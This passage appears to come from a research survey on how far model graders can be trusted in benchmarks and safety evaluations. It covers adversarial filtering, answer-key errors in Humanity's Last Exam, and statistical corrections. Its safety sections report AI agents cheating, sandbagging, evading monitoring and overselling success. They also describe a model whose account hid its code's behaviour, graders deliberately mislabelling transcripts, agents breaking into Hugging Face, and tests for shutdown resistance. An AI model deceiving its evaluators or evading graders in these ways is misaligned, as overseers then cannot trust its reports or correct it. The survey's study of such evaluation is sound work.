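Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, proposes a different division of labor between people and models. She rejects the common practice of having people correct a model's verdicts, because those verdicts anchor their judgment. She also thinks people do poorly when they give long answers a single overall score without help, because they get tired and their standards drift.

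In her prototype, an expert reads answers from several systems, in random order and without the systems' names, and highlights whatever matters or types a note about it. A model contributes only after this step, by turning the highlight or note into a clearly worded question that the expert can edit. The expert marks each item as something an answer must have, should have or should avoid. Before saving an item, the expert can see which answers the model would match to it, and reword it if the matches look wrong. The model then checks every answer against the finished list.

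Dietz reports no user study, but the first row of the table above comes from a similar arrangement, in which people wrote the nuggets and a model matched them. The resulting ranking disagreed with the fully human ranking on roughly 21% of pairs, compared with 25% when a model also wrote the nuggets. By that measure, human-written criteria help a little, and much of the disagreement comes from the matching, which Dietz would leave to the model.

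Other evidence on matching is mixed. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) reports that a model applying a TREC rubric made the same decision as people 86.7% of the time, but agreement corrected for chance was only 0.50. At TREC 2026, human assessment found 46% of the vital facts in the answers from Irankhah and colleagues, while automatic assessment found 8%. That is only one system, but a model that misses so many facts could easily change a ranking if it misses more in some systems' answers than in others.

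Human-written criteria do not eliminate circularity either. *Insider Knowledge* also used them, and its near-perfect scores show that the criteria must stay hidden. An expert who finds criteria by reading the systems' answers may also overlook a fact that none of the systems mentioned, which is pooling bias again. The expert can avoid this by typing notes, but only if they already know what is missing.

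### Where the two camps still differ

Both sides accept that model labels can separate strong systems from weak ones at low cost, but they disagree about what a high tau proves. Upadhyay and colleagues considered close agreement over 77 real runs enough to validate the method for ranking. Clarke and Dietz predict that the agreement will weaken as developers build model judges into their systems, so a test on earlier systems is weak evidence about later ones.

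They also differ on what makes a label authoritative. Upadhyay and colleagues found cases where they preferred UMBRELA's grade to the assessor's. For a query about cancer rates on the "east coast", an assessor gave the top grade to a passage about people of Eastern European Jewish heritage, which UMBRELA had marked irrelevant. Clarke and Dietz argue that search systems exist to serve people, so only people can decide what is useful, and a model's grade is just another prediction of what they would decide. They don't claim that assessors are always right.

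Some researchers support a limited role for model labels. *NormasTCU* (2026), which tests them on a Brazilian Portuguese collection, finds them usable for comparing systems by how near the top they place relevant documents, but inadequate for comparing them by how many relevant documents appear in the first ten results. It suggests model labels as a practical substitute when a project can afford only one human annotator. TREC's 2026 test used model grades from UMBRELA for 82 queries and human checks of nuggets for 25.

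## What goes wrong when models write or select the test questions?

Models can influence a test before anyone labels an answer, either because they write the questions or because developers use their answers to select them. Selection is common because new models quickly reach high scores on old benchmarks. To build a harder benchmark, developers often try candidate questions on existing models and keep only those the models get wrong, a method called adversarial filtering.

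In genetics, variants that a predictor missed could drop out of the benchmark, which inflated the predictor's score. Adversarial filtering instead lowers a model's score, because it removes the questions that model gets right. Suppose models A and B each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and B is right on 12 of the 20 that A misses. If developers keep only those 20 and both models repeat their answers, A scores 0% and B scores 60%, although they scored the same on the full set.

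### Filtering penalizes the filter's relatives

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this effect with 18 language models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used the AFLite algorithm, which trains many small classifiers on one model's internal representation of the questions and removes the questions that the classifiers reliably get right. They filtered four test sets with each model in turn, then scored all 18 models on the remaining questions.

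In one task, models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. After the strongest model filtered the set, none scored above 45%, and guessing would score about 33%.

Filtering most hurt the models that were built on the same pretrained model as the filtering model. They usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. The order of the other models also depended on which model had done the filtering. Some of this variation was probably noise, since a few answers can move a model several places when all the scores are close to chance.

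Much the same happened when people wrote questions to fool a model. In two rounds of one such dataset, the target model was RoBERTa-Large. It later scored well below chance on those questions, while most other models scored near chance.

Phang and colleagues advise against judging a test's difficulty by the score of the model that filtered it. They suggest that filtering with several different models could spread the handicap more evenly. They also found that filtering tended to keep questions on which human annotators had disagreed, especially when the filtering model was stronger, and using several models would not fix this. Such questions may be hard, ambiguous or mislabeled, and the filter does not distinguish between these cases.

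### Why wrong answer keys survive the filter

A question with a wrong answer key looks difficult because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. Suppose developers collect 1,000 questions, 20 of which have wrong keys, and keep only the questions their models are marked wrong on. If the models answer 90% of the 980 sound questions correctly, 98 of those remain. If the models are also marked wrong on all 20 miskeyed questions, the final test has 118 questions, and 17% of them are miskeyed.

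The share rises as the filtering models improve, even if the question writers are no more careless than before.

| Sound questions the models answer correctly | Sound questions kept | Miskeyed questions kept | Miskeyed share of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 490 | 20 | 4% |
| 90% | 98 | 20 | 17% |
| 95% | 49 | 20 | 29% |
| 99% | 10 | 20 | 67% |

The filtering models' answers to a few miskeyed questions will be marked correct because they make the same mistake as the question writer, but the filter then removes those questions. So most of the wrong keys that remain differ from the filtering models' answers, and they lower scores instead of inflating them. On a test with 17% wrong keys, a model that answered every question correctly would score only 83%.

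### The audits of Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known test built this way is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of expert-level questions in many fields from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe rejecting questions that models could answer and then putting the rest through two stages of human review. The technology news site The Decoder reports that the organizers tried 70,000 questions on leading models, that 13,000 were too hard for the models, and that 3,000 entered the first dataset.

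Nobody knows how many of the 70,000 questions had wrong answer keys. If 2% did, and the models failed all of those, they would make up about 11% of the 13,000 questions that reached human reviewers. The filter also helps explain why the best models failed 90% of the exam at its launch, since it had removed the questions that leading models could answer at the time.

Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) explains that the company offered rewards for finding errors in the exam until March 2025. It then removed the questions that people had correctly reported and finalized the exam at 2,500 questions. Models scored about the same as before. Models were also used a second time to filter questions for this version. If a model answered a question correctly with web search but not without it, a person checked whether the answer was easy to find online and, if so, removed the question.

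Later in 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, noticed errors in HLE's chemistry and biology questions while testing its agents on them. It reported that published research directly contradicted the answers to about 29% (± 3.7 points) of the text-only questions in those fields. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, HLE's expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

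The organizers replied with their own check of a health-focused subset. Experts disagreed with 18% of the answers, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count an answer as wrong. Much of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from how many experts have to object.

FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis and released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks. A company whose agents score poorly on a test has some interest in finding fault with it. If its agents also helped decide which answers were sound, the smaller set may favor those agents. Still, the organizers' own figures show that the errors were real and common.

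### Did the models correct their own exam?

Models had a larger part in the most extensive revision, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Zhai and colleagues worked at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Outside experts reviewed all 2,500 questions. Several leading models also attempted each question eight times, and Zhai and colleagues compared their answers with the official one. In-house experts made the final decisions and accepted 668 questions unchanged. For flawed questions that seemed repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections, models sometimes suggested others, and in-house experts chose among them. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The validity of the other 689 remained uncertain.

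Many revisions changed only the explanation that accompanies an answer, which does not affect scores, so the share of faulty questions is lower than the nearly three-quarters that were revised. Most models gained 30 to 40 points on the text-only questions whose wording or answer had changed, and 8 to 12 points on the text-only exam as a whole. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, the wording or answer must have changed in about a quarter of the text-only questions, which is close to the other audits' estimates.

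One corrected question concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often the second model accepts a draft if both are the same model. The original answer was that it doesn't always accept, because hardware rounds numbers slightly differently in the two steps. The corrected answer is that it always does, which is true in theory. Someone who had run such a system might defend the original answer, and models can appear to fail on questions like this, where practice and theory differ.

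Zhai and colleagues found that the models' stated confidence matched their accuracy better after the revision, and took this as evidence that the corrections were sound. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the mismatch between the two, fell from 63 to 28. Sound corrections would lower this error, but so would changing the answer key to match wrong answers that the models gave confidently.

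The Qwen models were also among those tested, but the one with full results, Qwen3-Max, does not seem to have benefited unusually. It gained 8.2 points on the whole exam, less than four of the other six models did. This comparison is a little uncertain because Qwen3-Max's original scores are identical to those of Claude Opus 4.5 on both sets of questions, which may be a copying error. The order of the seven models did not change, except that this tie was broken. However, if the experts had adopted mistakes that most models share, every model would have gained, and comparing the models would not reveal the problem.

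A later review suggests that the errors remaining in the answer key still mostly lower models' scores. For *The Missing Primitive* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, experts examined 200 text-only questions that Zhai and colleagues had accepted or revised. They excluded 18 as unsuitable and found wrong official answers in 15 of the other 182, or 8%. With those answers corrected, the strongest model tested gained 11 marks and lost none. If the earlier revision had often written models' mistakes into the key, some corrections should have lowered the model's score, though 15 corrections are too few to rule this out.

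Physics questions had similar problems. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed questions had official answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. The researchers chose questions that require several steps of reasoning, so the rate may differ for simpler ones.

An audit that checks only the questions where models disagree with the answer key cannot find wrong answers that the key marks as correct. Suppose a test has 100 questions and the key is wrong on ten, and on three of those it gives the same wrong answer as the model. An auditor who checks only the questions marked wrong can find the other seven errors and raise the model's score, but the three undeserved marks remain. To find those, the auditor also has to check questions that the model appears to have answered correctly. Adversarial filtering makes such undeserved marks rarer for the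 models used to filter, but newer models may still get them.

Several versions of the exam are now in use. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* mentions HLE-Rolling, which the organizers update with corrections and new questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the original among the firm's retired tests and uses a 1,000-question version called HLE-Diamond in its overall index. A score is hard to interpret without knowing the version, because correcting the answers alone can add ten points.

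### Easy questions that some model failed

Google DeepMind used a milder filter to build *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of simple tasks such as counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions in 136 groups of four closely related ones. Each group grew from a seed question that at least one of five models (two Gemini models, two Claude models and GPT-5.5) had failed at least once in four tries.

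This filter is much weaker than HLE's. Even if each of the five models answers a question correctly 98% of the time, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one of their 20 attempts fails, so some questions probably qualified through bad luck. The panel includes models from three companies, which spreads the disadvantage among them, but a model from a fourth company would not share it. Because of the filter, the scores also do not measure how often models fail at simple tasks in general.

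To qualify, a seed question also had to be easy to explain, solvable without expert knowledge, and surprising for a leading model to fail. None of these requirements is a check of the answer key, but they make one easier, because anyone can count mugs. (A careful reader might still ask which mugs are at the front.)

The results provide an indirect check on the answer keys. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, so at most 2% to 4% of the keys can be answers that a given model never gives, and wrong keys cannot be lowering these models' scores by much. Kelly and colleagues were more interested in consistency. The same five models got every question in a group right on all four tries for only 86% of the groups on average. A model that solves a question on some tries but not others is evidently inconsistent, even if the key is wrong.

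Google DeepMind has published 112 of the questions and is keeping 432 private. Keeping them private makes it harder for developers to train on the test, but it also prevents outsiders from auditing most of the answers as they did with HLE. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes a public contest, open until December 15, for everyday questions that models still get wrong. Winning entries may shape future versions. Models have become so accurate on simple questions that a large share of the entries they seem to get wrong could be ambiguous or have incorrect answer keys.

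### When a model writes the exam

A model that writes test questions can gain an advantage in two ways. It may write about things it handles well, which helps it even if every answer in the key is correct. It may also put its own mistakes in the key, so repeating them earns credit. Either could have helped GPT-5 come first on the engineering benchmark that GPT-5 Mini wrote.

*Silencer* (2025) finds that models generally do better on benchmarks they generated. The average bias was 0.103 on one task and 0.058 on another, where a positive value means that a model's own benchmark favors it. The bias varied widely between models, and model-written benchmarks tended to underrate some models regardless of which model wrote them.

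In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of writing a test from the effect of grading it. In their main experiments, models wrote the texts to be translated and graded the translations. Models had an advantage on texts they had written, and they favored their own translations when grading, as other model judges have been found to do. Together, the two effects produced a larger bias than either alone. This bias was large enough that each model ranked itself first, contrary to the ranking the other models agreed on.

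Even when asked for varied texts, each model still wrote texts that resembled one another in style and raised its own scores. Xu and colleagues designed a measure of the texts' diversity, and increasing diversity by that measure reduced the bias but did not remove it. They found the same bias in open-ended questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers.

Evaluators can also have several models write questions and exclude each model's own questions when scoring it. The models would then be scored on slightly different questions, so evaluators would have to adjust for difficulty. A model could still benefit from questions written by a closely related model, or by any other model that makes the same mistakes.

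## How far do safety and health evaluations depend on model graders?

Developers and outside groups each test models for dangerous medical advice, deception and cheating. A language model usually grades the results because answers can run to several paragraphs, and the record of an agent's work can be far longer. In some tests, a model also writes the scenarios and plays the user.

### Physicians write the criteria and a model applies them

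HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations. According to Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) in *JHealthBench-L*, physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation, with positive points for things a good answer should contain and negative points for errors and safety risks. The standard grader is OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1, so when OpenAI tests its own models this way, the model being tested and the grader come from the same company.

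OpenAI also published physicians' verdicts on whether answers met certain criteria, so other researchers can check a grader against them. On part of this data, Hisada and colleagues found that model graders agreed with physicians slightly less than physicians agreed with one another (an F1 of about 0.67 versus 0.73), though the physicians' own agreement was not high.

In the Japanese version of HealthBench that Hisada and colleagues built, two physicians who independently judged the same answers also disagreed often. They agreed on 76% of 911 criteria, or 0.51 after a correction for chance. Their total scores for an answer differed by an average of 0.235 on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging over many conversations cancels much of this noise, but it is hard to tell a good grader from a mediocre one with a small human check when physicians disagree this much.

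Models also had a larger role in the Japanese version. GPT-5.5 drafted the adapted criteria, and specialists accepted its proposal for 81% of them and rewrote only 4% from scratch. The main grader was Qwen3.8-27B. Seven of the 18 evaluated models, including Qwen3.8-27B itself, were Qwen models or built on one.

*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, has a much larger human check. Two separate groups of physicians judged the same 82,500 cases of whether an answer met a criterion. The model grader's F1 was 0.84 against one group and 0.81 against the other.

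A grader can agree with physicians on every criterion and still miss a dangerous error that no criterion mentions. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) had models that were not shown the criteria insert a single medical error, such as a wrong dose, into answers to HealthBench questions. Clinicians reviewed 117 of the altered answers and judged in about 80% of their reviews that the error would change a diagnosis or treatment. Yet the most common result was a tie in score between the original and the altered answer. Counting each tie as half a win, the original won only 60% of the time.

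Farrow and colleagues then rescored 2,039 pairs with graders from Google and the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ties were again the most common result. A physician applying the same criteria would presumably have missed many of these errors too, so comparing graders with physicians cannot reveal the problem. Adding a criterion for each known type of error helped the grader catch 91% of fabricated evidence, but it also often flagged real studies as invented, particularly ones published after its training data ended.

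### Models that probe other models

Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, automates more of the work. A researcher supplies a short instruction describing a situation. An "auditor" model acts out the situation with the model under test, simulating users and tools, and a "judge" model scores the transcript for deception, flattery and other faults. The first trial covered 14 models and 111 instructions, and The Decoder reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 performed best overall.

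Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has also used it. Anthropic later handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people would see the results as neutral. This makes the tool more independent, but whoever runs a test still chooses the judge model, and the handover doesn't make a Claude judge any more independent of Claude.

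Bloom, a companion tool, measures how often a model shows one chosen behavior. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) used it to test 16 models, including several Claude models, for resisting shutdown, encouraging delusions and two other behaviors. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the scenarios, played the users, simulated the tools and scored each transcript from 1 to 10.

To check the judge, Gupta and colleagues independently scored 40 transcripts themselves and compared their scores with those of 11 candidate judges. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with them most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. The researchers acknowledge that the Claude models probably did best partly because the team had refined the judge's instructions by looking at those models' mistakes. The 40 transcripts covered 12 behaviors, about three each, while the published results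 rest on 19,200 transcripts. The researchers picked the 40 from across the whole range of scores, which tends to produce a higher correlation than a typical batch would.

Gupta and colleagues ran a better check that did not depend on anyone's opinion. They instructed models to behave oddly, for example to flatter users, and hid the instructions from the judge. For nine of the ten quirks, Bloom scored the instructed model clearly higher than the same model without the instruction. For the tenth, self-promotion, the uninstructed model promoted itself just as much. This is good evidence that Bloom detects strong tendencies, though it could still miss subtle ones.

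Scores depend on the model that runs the conversations as well as on the judge. One quirk made a model increasingly cheerful as a conversation went on. The cheerful model scored about six points above its normal version when Opus 4.1 ran the conversations, but only one point above it when GPT-5 did. A low score may therefore mean only that the model running the conversations failed to draw the behavior out.

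### A tracker run by an outside firm

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security firm Gray Swan in December 2026, removes some of these conflicts of interest. The firm's researchers write the tests, keep the questions private and run each new model. The tracker's main page lists cheating scores but doesn't name the grader. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%.

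The lowest scores rest on very few verdicts. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a cheating test that has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. With one variant per scenario, there would be 125 runs, and Astra's 0.8% would be a single run. Sol's 1.1% suggests there were more runs, but even with 500, Astra's score would represent only four cases of cheating. If the grader had missed two others, Astra's true rate would be 1.2% and it could rank behind Sol. A few missed cases would be much less likely to change the order of Astra and Neon.

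### Why rare behavior is hard to count

Low rates are common outside tests too. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of evading monitoring and of overselling success, each in about 2% of sessions. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), which presents a model for office work, reports four confirmed cases of cheating, all on the same task, in 4,352 runs.

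Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of 10,000 transcripts, a true rate of 1%. The measured rate depends on how many of those 100 the grader catches and how many of the other 9,900 it wrongly flags.

| Real cases caught | Harmless transcripts flagged | Correct flags | False alarms | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 95 | 495 | 5.9% |
| 80% | 5% | 80 | 495 | 5.8% |
| 80% | 1% | 80 | 99 | 1.8% |
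| 80% | 0.2% | 80 | 20 | 1.0% |
| 50% | 0% | 50 | 0 | 0.5% |

Catching 95% of real cases instead of 80% barely changes the measured rate, because harmless transcripts outnumber real cases by 99 to 1, so false alarms largely determine it. If the grader catches 80% of real cases and has a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, the measured rate is correct, but only because 20 false alarms happen to offset the 20 real cases it misses.

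Grader errors also distort comparisons between models. Suppose a second model misbehaves in 2% of transcripts, twice as often as the first. A grader that catches 80% of real cases and flags 5% of harmless transcripts would report rates of 6.5% for the second model and 5.8% for the first, hiding most of the twofold difference. If the grader is related to the second model and flags only 4% of its harmless transcripts, the second model's reported rate falls to 5.5%, and it looks safer than the first. Experiments on self-preference have found biases much larger than one percentage point.

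A small set of human labels can't rule out grader errors. If a grader made no mistakes on 40 transcripts that humans labeled harmless, its false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as 7%.

### Who reads the transcripts?

Larger human checks are expensive because the transcripts can be enormous. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the independent evaluator METR investigated. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). METR had other AI agents do most of the reading, at a cost of roughly $400,000, and warned that these readers might have made errors nobody caught.

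Hall and Thompson quote a warning from METR that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, when reviewing a transcript, often accepted the agent's own view of events without question. A grader that accepts an agent's excuse for breaking a rule will miss the behavior it is supposed to detect. The agents also came from OpenAI, but METR's remark does not establish that another company's model would have been more skeptical.

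Hall and Thompson ran graders from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the same collection of METR transcripts, in which people had labeled agents' misbehavior. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the best graders caught nearly all cases of cheating and about 80% of cases of sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities. Most of the sandbagging was staged by researchers, who told a model to sabotage its task and then edited that instruction out of its reasoning, so natural cases may be harder or easier to spot.

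Hall and Thompson conclude that such graders are unsuitable where it is vital to catch nearly every case, but very useful for estimating how common a behavior is. If the behavior is rare, however, those estimates need to be corrected for false alarms. At a true rate of 1%, a grader with the error rates they found for sandbagging would report a rate nearly six times too high, and about six of every seven transcripts it flagged would be harmless. Hall and Thompson have only begun to study whether graders are more lenient toward models from the same company.

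A grader might also mislabel transcripts on purpose. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe staged tests in which models did this to influence what happened later.

### Scale, consistency and human review

Evaluators defend model graders mainly on the grounds that they scale. Anthropic argues that there are far more possible behaviors than researchers could test by hand. Gupta and colleagues needed only a few days to design and generate their four benchmarks. A rough measurement of many behaviors may well be more useful than a careful measurement of two or three.

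Evaluators also point out that graders are consistent. For *MedRealMM* (2026), a test built on Chinese online medical consultations, judges from Google, OpenAI and Moonshot scored answers by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to the same 200 cases. Their average scores differed by less than 3%, and each agreed with a panel of physicians about as well as with the other judges. Since no judge scored its own company's model, the comparison can't show whether judges favor those models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), two judges of misbehavior ranked eight models in the same order, and their chance-corrected agreement on individual responses was 0.80.

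That correction matters when behavior is rare. If two judges each flag 10 of 1,000 transcripts and have none in common, they agree on 98% of the transcripts but disagree on every one that either flagged. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges gave most answers the same label, such as "safe", so their raw agreement was high, but little of it remained after the correction.

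Model judges can also agree because they share a mistaken standard. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 judges with human raters on two benchmarks in Indian languages. On subjective criteria, the judges agreed with one another as much as people did, but they agreed with people only 58% to 66% as much as people agreed with each other. Most of the gap closed on the one criterion with a verifiable answer. Whether a reply encourages a delusion is more a matter of judgment than whether an agent edited its own grading script, which is fairly easy to verify.

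Human review of flagged cases is a further safeguard, and Anthropic designed Petri to pass the most concerning transcripts to people. Review works well against false alarms. In the example with 10,000 transcripts, a grader that catches 80% of real cases and flags 5% of harmless ones flags 575 transcripts in total. Careful reviewers would discard the 495 false alarms and report a rate of 0.8%, which is much closer to the true rate than the grader's 5.8%.

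But the 20 missed cases are among the 9,425 transcripts that nobody read, so reviewing the flagged transcripts more carefully will not find them. Even if reviewers also read 100 of the unread transcripts at random, they would have about an 80% chance of finding none of the missed cases. If the grader missed more cases from one model than from another, the review would not correct that bias.

Reviewers can also discard correct flags. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a researcher describes skimming runs in which graders had flagged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for cheating. The model's account of its work sounded so honest that the researcher suspected bugs in the graders. A closer look at the code showed that the graders were right. The numbers in the model's account differed slightly from those in its code, which hid what its solution was doing.

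## Can statistics recover a sound score from model-made labels?

A judge's mistakes do less harm if evaluators know how often it makes them. Evaluators usually estimate this with an audit. The judge labels every answer, and people label a random subset without seeing its verdicts. The evaluators then use that subset to estimate the judge's error and remove it from the full score.

The human labels are essential because a judge's verdicts alone cannot separate its bias from real differences in quality, as *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) explains. If a judge prefers longer answers, it may be biased toward length, or the longer answers may be better, and a correction based only on the verdicts has to assume one or the other. Among the fifteen judges in the study, the bias toward length was strong in cheap models and absent in leading ones, so an assumption that suits one judge may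 be wrong for another.

### Working backward from the judge's error rates

The oldest correction comes from epidemiology. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives it in a few lines, and the same steps work for a judge that passes or fails answers.

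Let *p* be the share of answers that are really good and *q* the share that the judge passes. The judge's sensitivity, *se*, is the share of good answers it passes, and its specificity, *sp*, is the share of bad answers it fails. The judge passes some good answers and some bad ones, so:

*q* = *se* × *p* + (1 − *sp*)(1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

*p* = (*q* + *sp* − 1) / (*se* + *sp* − 1)

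Suppose a judge passes 82% of a model's answers and has a sensitivity of 0.95. If its specificity is 0.70, the true rate is 0.52/0.65, or 80%. If its specificity is 0.50, the true rate is 0.32/0.45, or 71%. An evaluator who measured the specificity on one model and applied it to another could easily be nine points off. A judge that favors models from its own family, or makes the same mistakes as the model it is grading, will pass more of that model's bad answers, so its specificity will be lower for that model than for others.

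The formula is also fragile when the thing being counted is rare. If a grader catches 80% of misbehavior, flags 5% of harmless transcripts, and flags 5.75% of transcripts overall, the correction gives the true rate of 1%. But if the evaluators think the false-alarm rate is 4% instead of 5%, they get 2.3%, and at 6% they get a negative rate.

Edwards and colleagues give the example of an East African study in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from zero to almost 10%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the estimate of the test's specificity, which is based on 32 uninfected people in another study, one of whom tested positive.

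### Subtracting the judge's average error

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) proposed a newer method that doesn't need the sensitivity or specificity, for scientists who have many machine predictions and few measurements. For a judge, it amounts to measuring how much higher the judge scores the audited answers than people do, then subtracting that difference from the judge's score on the other answers.

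Suppose a judge passes 82% of 10,000 answers. On another 400 answers, chosen at random for the audit, the judge passes 81% and people pass 74%. The judge's pass rate is seven points too high, so the corrected estimate is 82 − 7 = 75%.

The precision of this estimate depends on how often the judge and the people disagree. Say they disagree on 44 of the 400 answers (11%): the judge passes 36 that people fail, and fails eight that people pass. Counting a wrong pass as 1, a wrong fail as −1 and agreement as 0, the variance of the judge's error is 0.11 − 0.07², or about 0.105. The variance of its verdicts on the 10,000 answers is 0.82 × 0.18, or about 0.148. So:

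standard error = √(0.105/400 + 0.148/10,000) ≈ 0.017

The 400 human labels alone would give an estimate of 74% with a standard error of 0.022. The evaluators would need about 690 human labels to reach a standard error of 0.017 without the judge. The judge's raw score of 82% is about seven points too high, but its standard error is only 0.004, so it looks far more precise than either estimate.

Subtracting the judge's error can also make the estimate less precise. If a model is right 90% of the time and the judge mislabels 10% of the answers, half in each direction, the judge's error varies more than the human labels do, and the evaluators would do better to use the human labels alone. PPI++, a tuned version of the method, avoids this by giving the judge less weight when it is less informative. In the example with 400 audited answers, the best weight is about 0.75, and the audit then gives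 an estimate as precise as about 760 human labels would.

The Rogan-Gladen formula gives a less precise estimate from the same audit. The judge passed 288 of the 296 answers that people passed and failed 68 of the 104 that they failed, so its sensitivity is 97% and its specificity 65%. The corrected score is 75.6%, with a standard error of 0.022, which is no more precise than the human labels alone. The formula uses the audit only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores the fact that people passed 74% of a random sample. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference is always more precise than the Rogan-Gladen formula when the audit is random and the samples are large.

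### Can evaluators reuse an old audit?

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, nevertheless recommend Rogan-Gladen, because evaluators often collect human labels once and keep using them. Suppose evaluators audited a judge on a set of answers, half of them good, and found a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70. The judge passed 62.5% of those answers, 12.5 points too many. It then passes 82% of the answers from a better model. Subtracting 12.5 points gives 69.5%. Rogan-Gladen gives 80%, which is correct if the judge's error rates haven't changed. Subtraction overcorrects in that case because the better model gives fewer bad answers for the judge to pass.

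Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge gives a more precise score than using the same human labels directly on the test. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to exceed about 85%, even in the most favorable case, where half of the answers are good. At 90% each, the judge helps only if the true score is between about 17% and 83%, and many of the scores that leading models get fall outside that range. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena beat human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

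On Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the correction removed most of the bias in six models' win rates, bringing the average error close to zero. The 95% intervals contained the true rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

Reusing an audit also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for every model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this by comparing two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on math and biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

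| Method | Math (true lead 0.3) | Biology (true lead 4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw scores | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both models | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++, separate audits | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, the shared correction turned a small lead for Gemma into a deficit of 33 points, with a 95% interval from −49 to −19. A reader would have confidently concluded that the worse model was better. With separate error rates, the interval ran from −64 to +53, which was too wide to show which model was better. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but exaggerated its lead.

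This happens because the formula divides by *se* + *sp* − 1, a measure of judge quality called Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. In biology, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, and dividing by a number that small magnifies every error. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, was also much worse at grading Gemma 3 than at grading Qwen. Its raw scores put Gemma 3 behind by 11.5 points, so belonging to the same family evidently didn't make its grading lenient here.

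The math result is more worrying in practice because an evaluator who checked would have seen no clear reason to avoid a shared correction. The difference in judge quality between the two models was small enough to be chance, yet the shared correction still produced a false lead for Qwen. Fiedler advises evaluators to report the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with intervals, and to make weaker claims when these are poor or differ between models. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and can let them vary between groups of items, but the evaluator still needs a source for those rates.

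Checking whether an old audit still applies to a new model requires fresh human labels for that model, which offsets much of the labeling saved by reusing the audit. Auditing every model separately seems safer, especially since developers may have trained the new model on the judge's outputs or built the judge into the system.

### How many human labels can a judge save?

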